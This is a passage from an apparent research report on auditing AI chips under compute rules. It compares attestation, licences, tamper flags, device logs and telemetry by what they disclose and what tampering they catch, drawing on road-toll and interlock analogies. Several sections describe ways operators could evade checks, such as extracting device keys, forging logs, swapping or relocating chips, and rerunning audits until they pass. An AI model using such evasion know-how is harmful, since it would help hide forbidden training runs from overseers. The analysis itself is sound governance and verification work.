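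According to the survey, training is much harder to prove than inference, and Gloria Z says that proofs already slow inference by several orders of magnitude. Full proofs of a frontier training run are therefore a long way off. These proofs also reveal more than the name "zero-knowledge" suggests. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier has to know which training procedure it is checking, and that procedure is often a trade secret.

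### Shavit's weight snapshots

The idea of auditing AI chips through committed logs goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In that design, the firmware copies the part of the model's weights held in a chip's memory. It does this at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

The copy goes into the operator's own storage. Its fingerprint either stays on the chip or is signed by the chip and sent to a server that the overseer trusts. The operator must also keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. At first, the operator gives the overseer only fingerprints of the transcript.

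Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips and collect their fingerprints. The operator then loads the matching transcripts onto a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster repeats short segments of the training and checks that they produce roughly the same weights. It also checks the transcripts against the rules and reports whether they passed, without the overseer ever seeing the data or the model.

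Although the overseer learns very little, the operator has to record a great deal. Each intermediate version of a large model may take up terabytes. Inspectors can't tell from one fragment of weights whether it came from a large run or a small one. Shavit therefore requires transcripts for every training run on the sampled chips, including runs too small for the rule to cover. A university group that rented some of the chips would have to keep complete records of its experiments to show that they were small.

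Shavit left several problems open. The firmware has to find the weights in a chip's memory, and could capture users' prompts if it copied too much. Nobody had a secure way to detect faked transcripts. Existing methods also couldn't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so he expected some chips would have to be exempt.

The power studies of 2026 have made progress in telling training from other work, though mostly on single chips. Other researchers have tried to rely less on reconstructing a run afterwards. The flexHEG processor would produce signed receipts during the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes putting recorders, such as power sensors and network cable taps, outside the chip because these could be added to chips already in use.

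The trusted cluster remains a weak point for privacy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that logging weights on chips is one to five years away. It also notes that repeating even part of a run means giving the cluster the whole transcript. Anyone who broke into the cluster could steal the model and the recipe for making it. Cryptographic proofs could eventually make the cluster unnecessary, but they are currently far too slow.

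### Who holds the log and who can demand it

Logs with the same contents can disclose very different amounts, depending on who keeps them. In Shavit's first option, the fingerprints stay on the chip and nobody receives anything until an inspection. In his second, they go to a server, and the chip can't resume work until the server confirms their arrival. The server's owner therefore learns that the chip is running and can stop it by not replying, so the operator depends on the overseer much as it would under a licence.

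An overseer who distrusts the operator will want to keep its own log. Software that the operator controls reports a GPU's built-in readings, so the operator could invent them or replay old ones. For this reason, Gargiulo and Kulp recommend an external probe that the auditor owns. But the auditor would receive the raw power trace and could analyse it for anything, including which model was running. A sealed recorder that opened only with keys from both sides would be a compromise, although both would have to trust whoever built it.

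The law can override these arrangements. In American civil cases, a company generally has to hand over relevant records in its possession, custody or control. Encrypting the records doesn't change this if the company has the key, because a court can order it to decrypt them. A company also can't refuse on the grounds that the records would incriminate it, although a person sometimes can. If the overseer holds the log, a litigant or another agency may try to get it from the overseer instead.

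A chip's signed log would also be unusually strong evidence. In a copyright case, for example, a committed list of training data could settle what a developer had used. Some people would welcome this use of logs, but it has nothing to do with tampering. A law that requires logs should specify whether anyone may use them for other purposes.

What logs reveal also depends on how long operators keep them. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would look for violations in the past few months, so operators would have to keep their transcripts at least that long. An operator couldn't protect itself by deleting them early, because the fingerprints would remain and Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. Keeping logs for less time would leave gaps unless inspections were more frequent. If logs lasted 30 days and inspectors came every 90, they would miss two-thirds of the record.

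### Whether an unread log is already surveillance

Critics can object that a log invades privacy as soon as the chip writes it. Researchers may avoid unpopular experiments even if no official ever opens the log. Someone could steal the log, or a later government could search it for conduct that was acceptable when it was logged.

Old logs can also become more revealing as analysis methods improve. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. By the end of November, several studies had reported them. An operator who agreed to a power log in April would have disclosed more than anyone could show at the time.

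The objection is weak for a tamper flag or a count of restarts, because logging them would hardly change anyone's research. It is much stronger for second-by-second power readings, packet records and weight snapshots. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some ways of verifying what chips do could enable far-reaching monitoring and control. It suggests limiting the regulator to data that chip owners provide voluntarily. That would protect privacy, but an operator that had tampered with its chips would not volunteer the data.

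Defenders of logs have three main replies. The first is to delete them quickly. Once the operator has erased an entry and its secret random number, the remaining fingerprint is useless to a thief or a future government. Deletion is the best protection against new methods of analysis, but it works only if the operator carries it out, and a court can order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete.

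The second option is to let the operator hold the key that decrypts the log. The overseer then can't read the log in secret, and a thief who breaks into the overseer's systems gets only encrypted data. But if refusing to open the log counts as evidence of guilt, the operator knows about each reading and can do little to prevent it.

The third option is to allow inspectors to read logs only on stated grounds, such as a tamper flag or a series of missed attestations. This would stop an overseer from searching logs out of curiosity. However, a cheat who avoided setting off the flag and kept the attestations normal would never give grounds for a search, so inspectors would still need to open some logs at random. They could begin with totals and open the detailed records only if the totals were inconsistent. O'Gara and colleagues say that rules will be needed on how third parties may access and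 act on such information.

Operators may already hold much of the information that device logs would record. Ansari notes that cloud companies record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool also collects telemetry. For these companies, a basic power log might add little new data. The main change would be that they could no longer freely edit or delete the log.

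## How much disclosure it takes to catch tampering

An overseer can be fairly sure of detecting some kinds of tampering by examining a few hundred chips out of 10,000. Other kinds could go unnoticed even if it read a full log from every chip every second. Detection depends mainly on how the operator tampered and whether the evidence comes from the altered chip itself.

### What it means to catch tampering

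An overseer may only want to know whether anyone has altered a chip in a fleet. Detecting an alteration would justify an inspection, and the chance of detection may deter an operator that wants to avoid getting caught. To disable the altered chips, the overseer also has to know which ones they are, and this usually takes more data. For example, a weekly count of pseudonyms can show that 500 chips are missing but not which 500.

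The overseer also has to discover tampering before a forbidden run finishes. At 10^15 operations a second each, 10,000 chips need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations. If they attest once a month, the overseer can discover altered firmware while most of the run remains. With daily attestation, the overseer would discover it at most a few weeks sooner but receive 30 times as many records. An operator with ten times as many chips could finish in a tenth of the time, so it would have to attest more often.

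Nuclear inspectors set explicit detection goals. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon. An overseer of AI chips would need a similar goal to work out how much data it had to collect.

### Which audits notice which tampering

An operator could alter a chip's firmware, alter the chip physically or move it out of the overseer's sight. Each audit notices some of these changes and misses others:

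| What the operator does | Attestation | Expiring licence | Device log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads altered firmware | Shows the change | Shows it only if renewal requires an attestation | May record the restart |
| Alters the chip but can't read its device key | Usually misses it | Misses it if the operator keeps renewing | Shows it if a tamper sensor went off |
| Extracts the device key | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, because the operator can forge new entries |
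| Moves the chip elsewhere | Shows a gap if the chip stops answering | Shows a lapse if the operator stops renewing | Shows a gap when inspectors ask for the log |

Attestation works best against altered firmware, but as Gloria Z explains, it proves only what a chip loaded at launch. If an attacker later exploits a bug in approved firmware, the fingerprint stays the same and attestation doesn't detect the attack.

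A chip that has been moved out of the building may not leave a gap either, because it can answer challenges over the internet from another country. Only a location check would show that it had moved. A gap, like a lapsed licence, can also have an innocent explanation.

### How many chips to examine

Some tests are too intrusive or expensive to run on every chip, such as reading a detailed log or taking the chip out of its server. The overseer can test a random sample instead. If it examines *n* chips out of *N*, each altered chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. With *K* altered chips,

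chance of missing them all ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*.

For a fleet of 10,000, this gives the following sample sizes:

| Altered chips | Chips to examine for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 10 | 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The number of chips an overseer has to sample to catch tampering depends more on the share that are altered than on the size of the fleet. If 1,000 chips out of 100,000 are altered, a sample of about 300 is enough. If only ten are altered, the overseer has to examine about 25,900.

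The sample size therefore depends on how many chips a cheating operator has to alter. An operator running a whole job of 10^26 operations on altered chips would need about 3,200 of them working at full speed for a year. With that many altered chips in a fleet of 10,000, the overseer would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by examining eight chips from the fleet.

An altered chip could also sign a receipt that understates the computation behind a result. Intact chips would accept the receipt and keep computing, so a handful of altered chips might let the whole fleet exceed the cap. The overseer would then have to examine thousands of chips to find an altered one. Audits can be less intrusive if nobody can break the rule without altering many chips.

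Finding one altered chip doesn't identify the rest. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are altered, a sample of 295 contains about three of them on average. The overseer could examine the whole fleet only when the sample gives a suspicious result, so an honest operator would open just 295 logs.

### What the arithmetic assumes

These figures hold only if the test detects every altered chip examined. If it detects only half of them, the overseer must examine about twice as many chips, 590 instead of 295. If it detects none, examining every chip won't reveal any tampering.

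False alarms also increase disclosure. If a test wrongly flags 1% of intact chips, a sample of 295 from an honest fleet produces about three alarms. The same sample from a fleet with 100 altered chips would add about three real detections. Unless the overseer ran a second, more reliable test before demanding every log, it would regularly demand them from honest operators.

The overseer also has to choose the chips at random and keep the choice secret until the last moment. An operator that picked the sample itself would pick intact chips. An operator with enough notice could swap altered chips for intact ones or reinstall the approved firmware.

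The US Chip Security Act could allow this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several mechanisms that the Commerce Department could require. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating chips before the auditors arrived.

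Spreading the sample over time makes inspections harder to predict but delays detection. If 1% of chips are altered, examining 25 a month gives a 22% chance of finding an altered chip in the first month and about 95% after a year. By then, 10,000 chips could have performed 10^26 operations three times over.

### The chip as its own witness

Attestations and signed logs are only as credible as the device key that signs them. The maker's certificates show that the key belongs to a genuine chip, but not that the chip still holds the only copy of it.

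Researchers with physical access have extracted such keys from other kinds of secure hardware. Anyone who did this to an AI chip could use an ordinary computer to sign whatever the overseer expected to see. The altered chip's reports would look exactly like an intact chip's, so a normal report would be no evidence of whether the chip had been altered. If the overseer thought there was a 10% chance of tampering before reading the reports, it should still think so afterwards, however many there were.

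More frequent reports therefore help only against attackers who lack the key. Suppose attackers extract the key in 60% of cases. Signed reports could then catch at most 40% of attacks, no matter how often the chips sent them.

An operator could forge a detailed report by copying power readings, temperatures and operation counts from an intact chip doing permitted work, which avoids having to invent figures that fit together. Detail helps more when the overseer can compare the report with a source the operator doesn't control. For example, an intact chip's log might show that it received data from a neighbouring chip whose own report listed it as idle. This comparison fails if the altered chips communicate only with one another.

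Even when the key is safe, the readings can be unreliable. Ansari considers today's performance counters the weakest of three metering approaches when facing an adversary, because firmware can access them. He would use them in the near term for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and rely on sealed processors where more is at stake.

Signed reports are still useful against an operator that can modify firmware but has no laboratory for attacking chips. Ansari distinguishes between commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. A simple attestation may be enough for many companies. If a state can extract keys, a more detailed report would reveal more about honest operators without exposing the state's cheating. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with relying on trusted hardware is auditing the hardware.

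### Evidence from outside the chip

An inspector who examines a chip's enclosure for drill marks or a broken mesh doesn't have to trust the device key or learn what the chip computed. But this requires an enclosure, and Ansari notes that Petrie's embedded off-switches are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary. Inspectors would also see the building, the equipment and how the operator arranges it, which some operators may guard more closely than a count of operations.

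An electricity meter is less intrusive. If 10,000 H100s run at full power for 30 days, they use about 5 million kilowatt-hours. If 500 of them reported being idle while running at full power, the site would use up to 5% more electricity than the reports implied. The overseer could notice this from one meter reading a month, without a second-by-second power log from each chip.

The meter would miss smaller frauds. With 100 altered chips, the difference would be at most 1%, which changes in cooling could easily hide. An overseer could use the meter to look for large-scale cheating and inspect a random sample of enclosures for the rest. The two checks together might catch more than a detailed stream of signed reports, and they would reveal less about the operator's work.

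### Why the overseer needs a list of chips

An overseer needs a list of each operator's chips, both to notice when one is missing and to draw a random sample. The list discloses how much computing power each operator has and, over time, how fast that is growing.

A total count of chips reveals less than a list of serial numbers but is easier to cheat. An operator could sell 100 registered chips abroad and replace them with 100 smuggled ones without changing the total. The list would expose the swap.

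According to Rehman, the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. She thinks the department should be required to keep these records, partly because they could later help verify a treaty. That may be a good reason to keep them, but it also shows that people can propose new uses for an anti-smuggling list before the list exists.

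A cryptographic commitment could keep most of the list private. The operator would commit to all its serial numbers in a Merkle tree, and the overseer would then choose 295 positions at random. The operator would reveal only those entries and present the matching chips. It would also have to prove that no serial number appeared twice, because otherwise it could list an intact chip again in place of an altered one. The overseer would still have to compare the total with sales records, including resales, to check that the operator hadn't left any chips out.

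### Spot checks on private road tolls

Road tolls raise a similar problem. A government may want to charge drivers according to where and when they drive without recording every journey. A device in the car can calculate the toll, but the driver can cheat by switching it off.

In *VPriv* (2009), Popa, Balakrishnan and Blumberg proposed checking a few journeys from outside the car. The car uploads its positions under random tags that the driver has committed to in advance. At the end of the month, the driver calculates the toll and proves it is correct without revealing which tags are hers. During the month, hidden cameras or police cars record number plates at random places. If they record her car, she has to show that it uploaded a position close to that place and time, which reveals only a location the police already know.

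If a driver has a probability *p* of being checked in any minute, the chance of at least one check in *m* minutes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. Popa and colleagues say that with *p* = 1/500, the chance reaches 95% after about 598 minutes. Their formula gives 1,496 minutes; 598 is correct for *p* = 1/200. Their conclusion that a cheating driver is unlikely to get through a month unchecked still holds, because they estimate that an average American drives for about 1,680 minutes a month.

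They also replayed a year of journeys by 27 limousine drivers, mostly around Boston, counting each day's driving as a separate path. With 20 simulated police cars at random spots on busy roads, they observed about 90% of the 4,826 paths. Limousine drivers spend many hours a day on the road, so an ordinary driver would be harder to catch.

*PrETP* (2010), by Balasch, Rial and colleagues, describes a road-toll system that keeps a car's positions in the car. A device in the car sends the total toll and a cryptographic commitment for each stretch of road, and opens a commitment only if a spot check matches it. A camera provides independent evidence for the check, so it doesn't rely on the device's reports alone. The system is designed to detect tampering rather than prevent it, so the device needs no trusted components, and the prototype cost $500.

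The amount of data a car sends is a poor guide to how much it discloses. Balasch and colleagues estimate that a car driven 1,500 km a month would send just under 2 megabytes of commitments and proofs, compared with 2.05 megabytes if it reported every position. They also suggest that the car could send only a fingerprint of its monthly message and produce the whole message if the authority chose to check that month. An AI chip's log could work in much the same way.

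### Drivers who share camera locations

Both systems show drivers where the authority saw them. *The Phantom Tollbooth* (Meiklejohn, Mowery and colleagues, 2011) pointed out that drivers could pool this information to map the cameras, then switch off their devices where there were no cameras. This was a realistic threat because drivers already shared the locations of speed cameras.

The Milo system hides from the car which location the authority is checking. The car encrypts the record for each stretch of road under a label made from the place and time. During an audit, the car helps the authority get the key for one label without learning which label it is. The authority tries the key on every record from that month, and the key decrypts only the matching one.

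For San Diego County, with 1.8 million vehicles, Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated that computing these audits would cost $72,000–432,000 a year. The alternative was to keep the cameras moving so that a map of them would be useless. By their calculation, one audit car driving around the clock would have about a 30% chance of seeing a given driver in a month, and two would have about 51%. Reaching 99% would take 13 cars and cost more than $1 million a year.

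Hiding the check from the driver also makes the check easier for the authority to abuse. The driver can see how many locations the authority asks about but not which ones, so the authority could ask about places where it had no camera. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that an independent group could audit the authority. They also acknowledge that drivers who see a camera can report it, and that anyone accused of cheating is entitled to see the photograph. Adding more cameras has a drawback, because their records would eventually amount to surveillance.

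AI chips could use the same combination of private records and occasional outside checks. If the overseer put sensors in only a few buildings, operators could collude to work out which sites had none. Inspectors could reduce this risk by drawing a new random sample each time, since earlier samples would give no clue to the next. Milo's method might also let an inspector check a log entry without the operator learning which one.

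But a camera can photograph a car on a public road without the driver's help. Chips work inside private buildings, so the overseer needs the operator to admit an inspector or install a sensor, and the operator knows when that happens. Popa and colleagues note that a fine can deter a rational driver if the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment exceeds the toll avoided, although they add that this chance must still be appreciable. An unpaid toll costs little, but a single forbidden training run could do lasting harm, so an overseer of AI chips may need to detect nearly every attempt.

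These three papers tested software, simulated journeys and estimated costs. They didn't test whether spot checks would stop real drivers from cheating.

### Closer monitoring of alcohol interlocks

Alcohol ignition interlocks provide evidence about real people who have a reason to cheat. An interlock prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, and it requires further tests at random times during the journey. Like a chip with local enforcement, it applies the rule itself. It also keeps a log, which, according to *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, designers originally added to detect circumvention. The log reveals this by recording that the engine started without a breath test.

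The block itself reduces violations. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that reviews research, describes two trials in Maryland with drivers who had several alcohol-related offences. In one, 5.9% of drivers assigned to interlocks committed an alcohol-related traffic violation over two years, compared with 9.1% of the control group. In the other, the interlock group had 32% fewer such violations over four years.

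In *The Effects of Closer Monitoring on Driver Compliance with Interlock Restrictions* (2011), Zador, Ahlin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,168 repeat offenders in Maryland's interlock programme to standard monitoring by the state's Motor Vehicle Administration or closer monitoring by staff at Westat, a research company. They used the interlocks' logs to compare failed tests, refused retests and disconnected devices per 1,000 engine starts. The closely monitored drivers complied better, even though both groups had devices that blocked the car and kept a log.

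The result suggests that a log does more good when someone reads it and follows up. But closer monitoring also meant more contact with the drivers, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from reading the logs. The researchers also used the interlocks' own records to measure compliance, so a driver who falsified the log or drove another car would have looked compliant. An AI chip's log likewise comes from the device being monitored.

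A count of engine starts could help expose drivers who avoid their interlock by using another car, because they would rarely start the car fitted with it. Interlock logs already record every start, and a count reveals much less than a record of journeys. This check would work less well for AI chips, because an operator may have good commercial reasons to leave them idle.

Logs also show an overseer what the block has prevented. Maryland MVA's *Ignition Interlock Program Status Report FY2023* counts nearly 3,000 attempts to start or drive a car above the legal alcohol limit that year, which the state knows about only because the interlocks keep records. A chip's log of blocked training runs could be similarly useful, but it would reveal something about the operator's plans even if no chip had been altered.

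The drivers in the Maryland trial had already broken the law, which makes it easier to justify reading their logs. An AI operator with a clean record has a stronger claim to be left alone between random checks. Few of the drivers would have had the skill or equipment to forge a log, so the trial is better evidence about careless or reluctant users than about a state that can extract device keys.

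The interlock logs began as a check for circumvention, but some states now also use them to help decide how long a driver must keep the device. Researchers found that drivers with many lockouts were more likely to reoffend after the device came off, and these states passed laws to keep it on those drivers' cars for longer.

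## The hybrid designs compared

Weekly anonymous attestation and a tamper flag that inspectors read on a random sample of chips disclose the least information for the tampering they can detect. They work best together, because attestation detects altered firmware and the flag detects physical attacks. The other designs either disclose more while detecting roughly the same amount of tampering, or detect very little.

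### Eight designs side by side

The baseline is silent enforcement, in which the chip applies its rule and reports nothing. Each of the other designs adds one audit.

| Design | What leaves the chip | Who receives it | Linkability | Tampering it catches | What it misses | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent enforcement | Nothing | Nobody | None | None | Any successful attack | The protection on every chip |
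| Daily identified attestation | Identity and firmware versions | The verifier, and often the chip maker | Permanent | Altered firmware; chips that stop answering | Physical changes that leave the key working; stolen keys | Device keys and the maker's certificates |
| Weekly anonymous attestation | Proof of approved firmware, with a pseudonym | The verifier | Within one week | The same, as a shortfall in the count | The same, and which chips are missing | Device secrets, the issuer and the expected count |
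| Date-based licences issued in bulk | Nothing; the operator sends a list of chip IDs | The licence issuer | By chip ID, month to month | Little; a lapse may point to a missing chip | Freed chips that the operator keeps renewing | The chip's clock and the issuer's signing key |
| Licences metered by computation | A request whenever an allowance runs out | The licence issuer | By chip ID, with its rate of use | Little; a lapse may point to a missing chip | Freed chips that the operator keeps renewing | The chip's counter and the issuer's signing key |
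| Tamper flag read on inspection | One bit per sampled chip | The inspector | Sampled chips only | Attacks that set off the sensor | Attacks that avoid the sensor | The sensor and the random draw |
| Full log read on inspection | A detailed record per sampled chip | The inspector | Sampled chips and their jobs | Sensor alarms, gaps and unexplained work | Forged logs | Device keys, the logging firmware and the inspector |
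| Continuous telemetry | Power, temperature and utilisation | The overseer or the chip maker | Permanent, second by second | Gaps and unusual activity | Invented or copied readings | The reporting software and everyone who can see the data |

Anonymous attestation detects nearly everything that identified attestation does, although it doesn't show which chips failed. Date-based licences are better for privacy than metered ones, because metering reveals how heavily the chips are used without making tampering much easier to detect. Both kinds of licence mainly give the issuer control over the chips, and neither is a strong audit.

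The enclosure can make attestation more useful. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an enclosure that wipes the chip's signing key when it detects tampering. The chip can then no longer attest, so the attack shows up in the weekly count. Inspections are still needed to find attacks that the enclosure misses but that leave a visible trace.

Every design that relies on signatures also relies on the chip maker. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that attestation fails if a chip's secrets leak or if the maker mishandles the keys it uses to vouch for its chips. Someone could also compromise chips during manufacture. To detect this, Aarne and Petrie would test about one in every 1,000 finished devices, which gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. These factory tests reveal nothing about what an operator later does with its chips, so they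 add some detection with almost no loss of privacy.

### One data centre over a year

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 chips for a year under each design. Inspectors visit once and examine 295 chips, which gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip if 1% of the 10,000 are altered and the test never misses one.

| Design | Records in a year | What an observer could infer |
|---|---|---|
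| Silent enforcement | None | Nothing |
| Daily identified attestation | 3.65 million signed reports | When each chip arrived, moved or went offline, and how quickly the operator installs updates |
| Weekly anonymous attestation | 520,000 reports, which give 52 weekly counts | How many working chips the operator has |
| Monthly licences in bulk | 12 requests | Which chips the operator still wants to use |
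| Metered licences, each for 30 days at full use | About 122,000 requests at full use, or 61,000 at half use | How busy each chip is |
| Tamper flag | 295 one-bit readings | Whether a sensor in the sample went off |
| Full log with 30 days of power readings | 295 logs containing 765 million readings | When the sampled chips were training models or answering users |
| Continuous telemetry, once a second | 315 billion readings of each quantity | The same for every chip, all year, as it happens |

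Each licence request lists all 10,000 chips, so twelve requests give the issuer the same inventory that the attestation verifier gets from 3.65 million attestations, though updated monthly instead of daily. The issuer doesn't learn when each chip was on, and it doesn't learn any network address if the operator delivers the list by hand.

One inspection a year is also too few, because these chips could begin and finish a run of 10^26 operations between visits. Four visits a year would produce 1,180 tamper readings, which is still very little data.

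Some commercial systems attest far more often than once a day. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one that runs customers' work on machines owned by strangers. Each virtual machine attests about every 72 minutes, always from the same IP address. At that rate, 10,000 chips in eight-GPU virtual machines would produce about 9 million attestations a year. Customers with sensitive data on a stranger's machine have reason to want such frequent attestation, but an overseer looking for training runs that last months doesn't need it.

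Telemetry can be made much more private, but it then stops working as an audit. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for chip designers to learn how customers use their GPUs. Each GPU occasionally measures its own performance, encrypts a summary and sends it through the anonymity network Tor. One server adds up the encrypted summaries without being able to read them, and the chip designer decrypts only the totals. In a simulation with 100,000 GPUs, the system covered over 99% of applications within eight hours and slowed the GPUs by 0.045% on average.

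Users have to trust the two servers not to collude. If the servers don't collude, the designer learns what the GPUs are doing as a whole but not what any one GPU is doing. An overseer with the same data couldn't find 500 altered chips among the rest. Participation is also voluntary, so a cheat could opt out.

### Trade secrets, locations and customers' data

Full logs and telemetry pose the greatest risk to an operator with trade secrets, because they can show when it trains models and sometimes which model it is running. Metered licences reveal less but still show how much computing it does. Identified attestation might worry the operator much less, because rivals gain little from a list of firmware versions. The tamper flag could worry it more, because an inspector who comes to read the flag also sees how the operator has arranged its machines.

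A state that wants to hide where its chips are would rank the designs differently. An inspection reveals the location exactly, and attestation over the internet reveals it roughly. Avellar rates methods by how much access the overseer needs, so location checks based on signal delay are rated "not invasive" and on-site inspections "invasive". But for a state with a secret data centre, a location check is invasive even if nobody enters the building.

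Such a state could carry licences, or the challenges and replies for anonymous attestation, on a storage device. Inspections are harder to replace, but Avellar describes an alternative called random return requests. The overseer picks a serial number, and the owner has 24–48 hours to ship that chip to a collection point such as a US embassy. The deadline helps show that the chip was already in the country, but it doesn't reveal which building the chip came from.

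Avellar proposes this as a location check, but inspectors could also examine the chip for tampering while they had it. A state might still object to sending its chips to a foreign embassy, especially if the chips carried logs it hadn't encrypted.

A customer that rents chips to process medical records cares most about keeping their content private. Attestation doesn't reveal any of that content, and the customer may demand frequent attestation as evidence that the cloud company can't read the records. Silent enforcement provides no such evidence, so it is worse for this customer than identified attestation. The main threats are logs that contain copies of a model or details of network traffic, and telemetry detailed enough to show what the customer is running.

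### If device keys are easy to extract

Attestation, signed logs and telemetry would no longer catch dishonest operators if device keys were easy to extract. Logs and telemetry would then compare even worse with the other designs, since they disclose the most. The tamper flag would still be useful if inspectors looked for physical damage, but not if they relied on a signed answer from the chip.

An overseer would then need more evidence from outside the chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to compute fingerprints of all the data passing through. An auditor can later demand the original data behind any fingerprint, and the operator can't substitute something else. This is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results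 of hidden work through those cables.

The design does not need a processor that both sides have to trust. Cankaya and colleagues have specified it but not yet built a demonstration device, which they expect would take a small team of engineers a few months. It could also be a poor choice for customers, because someone has to keep the original traffic to answer a challenge, and that traffic may include customers' conversations.

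### Checking more closely only with cause

Cankaya and colleagues limit the disclosure with two layers. The taps always record fingerprints, but the auditor must issue a challenge to have the contents checked. The data then goes to a facility designed to check it while preserving privacy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar combination, with simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for private computations.

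Avellar suggests using three layers of checks to detect chip smuggling. Delay-based location checks would run continuously, and occasional video inspections would confirm their results. Inspectors would visit in person only for high-risk exports or when something looked wrong.

Combining methods also makes each one harder to cheat. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar reports that the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to deceive inspectors. A dummy can't answer a cryptographic challenge, so Avellar suggests using attestation to confirm that a chip is real. A computer with a stolen key could answer the challenge, but an inspector would notice if the GPUs were missing.

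The privacy of a layered design depends on how often the fuller check happens. If the routine check discloses an amount *d* each year, and the fuller check discloses *F* each time and happens *t* times a year, the total is

*D* = *d* + *tF*.

For an honest operator, *t* consists entirely of false alarms and random inspections.

### How often false alarms would occur

Chips fail for ordinary reasons, and a broken chip stops attesting. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year. If the overseer could demand detailed logs whenever a chip stopped attesting, ordinary failures would let it do so about every eight days.

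The overseer could wait until ten chips disappeared in the same month. If failures are independent and average 45 a year, an honest operator would reach ten in a month about once in 16 years. But an operator that secretly removed two chips a month, or 24 over a year, would have about a 63% chance of staying below ten in every month of that year.

A better intermediate step is to ask the operator for the broken chips. This would account for most honest losses without revealing anything about the operator's work, and the overseer could use the detailed logs only for chips the operator couldn't hand over.

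Location checks could cause many more false alarms. The unsigned memo on location checks uses a 95% limit, so about 5% of honest readings could fail. With one reading a day from each of 10,000 chips, that would be about 500 false alarms a day. The memo's design would therefore flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days. If failures were independent, requiring five in a row would reduce the false alarms to about one a year.

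Chips in the same building share an internet connection, so a change in the network could make all 10,000 fail their checks until someone fixed the problem. The memo recommends examining the network route and consulting internet providers before any formal investigation. This would avoid some unnecessary inspections, but consulting a provider might reveal that its customer was under suspicion.

Enclosures can also give false alarms. O'Gara and colleagues warn that in a cluster of thousands of chips, even a small rate of false alarms could interfere with training. If a false alarm also wiped the chip's signing key, the operator would look guilty of tampering.

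Even at one a year per operator, false alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose one operator in 100 cheats and sets off one real alarm a year, while each honest operator sets off one false alarm. Only one alarm in 100 would then be real. An alarm that unreliable would justify asking for an explanation, but hardly reading a month of detailed logs.

### Who decides that there is cause

If the overseer decides when a fuller check is justified, it may be able to create the grounds for one itself. Avellar notes that an attacker who controls the servers used for location checks can falsify the signal delays. An overseer that owned those servers could do the same to make a compliant chip look suspicious. This would be harder if independent parties owned some of the servers.

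The overseer can also gain power by how it interprets unclear results. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a slow reply means a chip could be in a forbidden place, regulators could assume that it is. This prevents operators from using slow connections to hide a chip's location, but it also means that a poor connection could be enough to justify an inspection.

Another option is to let the exporter make the first decision about what to report. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act as first introduced would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The exporter would have to decide what was credible. It might hesitate to accuse a large customer, or it might report too much to protect itself from penalties.

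A fixed threshold, such as ten missing chips in a month, leaves less room for abuse, but a cheat who knows it can stay below it. The overseer may therefore also want to use other evidence. Avellar recalls that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspections of particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country.

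Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations of AI chip rules and report them to an international body. This could expose cheats whose chips pass every routine check. But an operator can't easily dispute secret evidence, so an independent panel would need to see it before authorising a fuller check.

Random inspections don't require anyone to find cause, but someone still has to pick the chips at random. Cankaya and colleagues use coin-flip protocols to generate random numbers that neither side controls. In a simple version, each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and then both reveal their numbers and add them together. The overseer and the operator could use the sum to choose which chips to inspect. They would have to treat a refusal to reveal a number as a failed check, because otherwise a side that didn't like the result could back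 out.

The overseer also needs to specify the fuller check in advance. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to prove an audit's result without disclosing the audited software. It cautions that a pass shows only that one audit, with particular settings, gave that result. The developer might have failed others. An operator that could choose the settings might repeat a private check until it passed, then show the overseer only the last result.

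## Whether limits on disclosure hold over time

An audit that discloses little at first may disclose more later through function creep, in which people start using data or a channel for more than its original purpose. The usual argument is that collecting more data takes little extra effort once a channel exists, that demand for the data grows as other people find uses for it, and that the company or legislature that promised to limit collection can change its mind.

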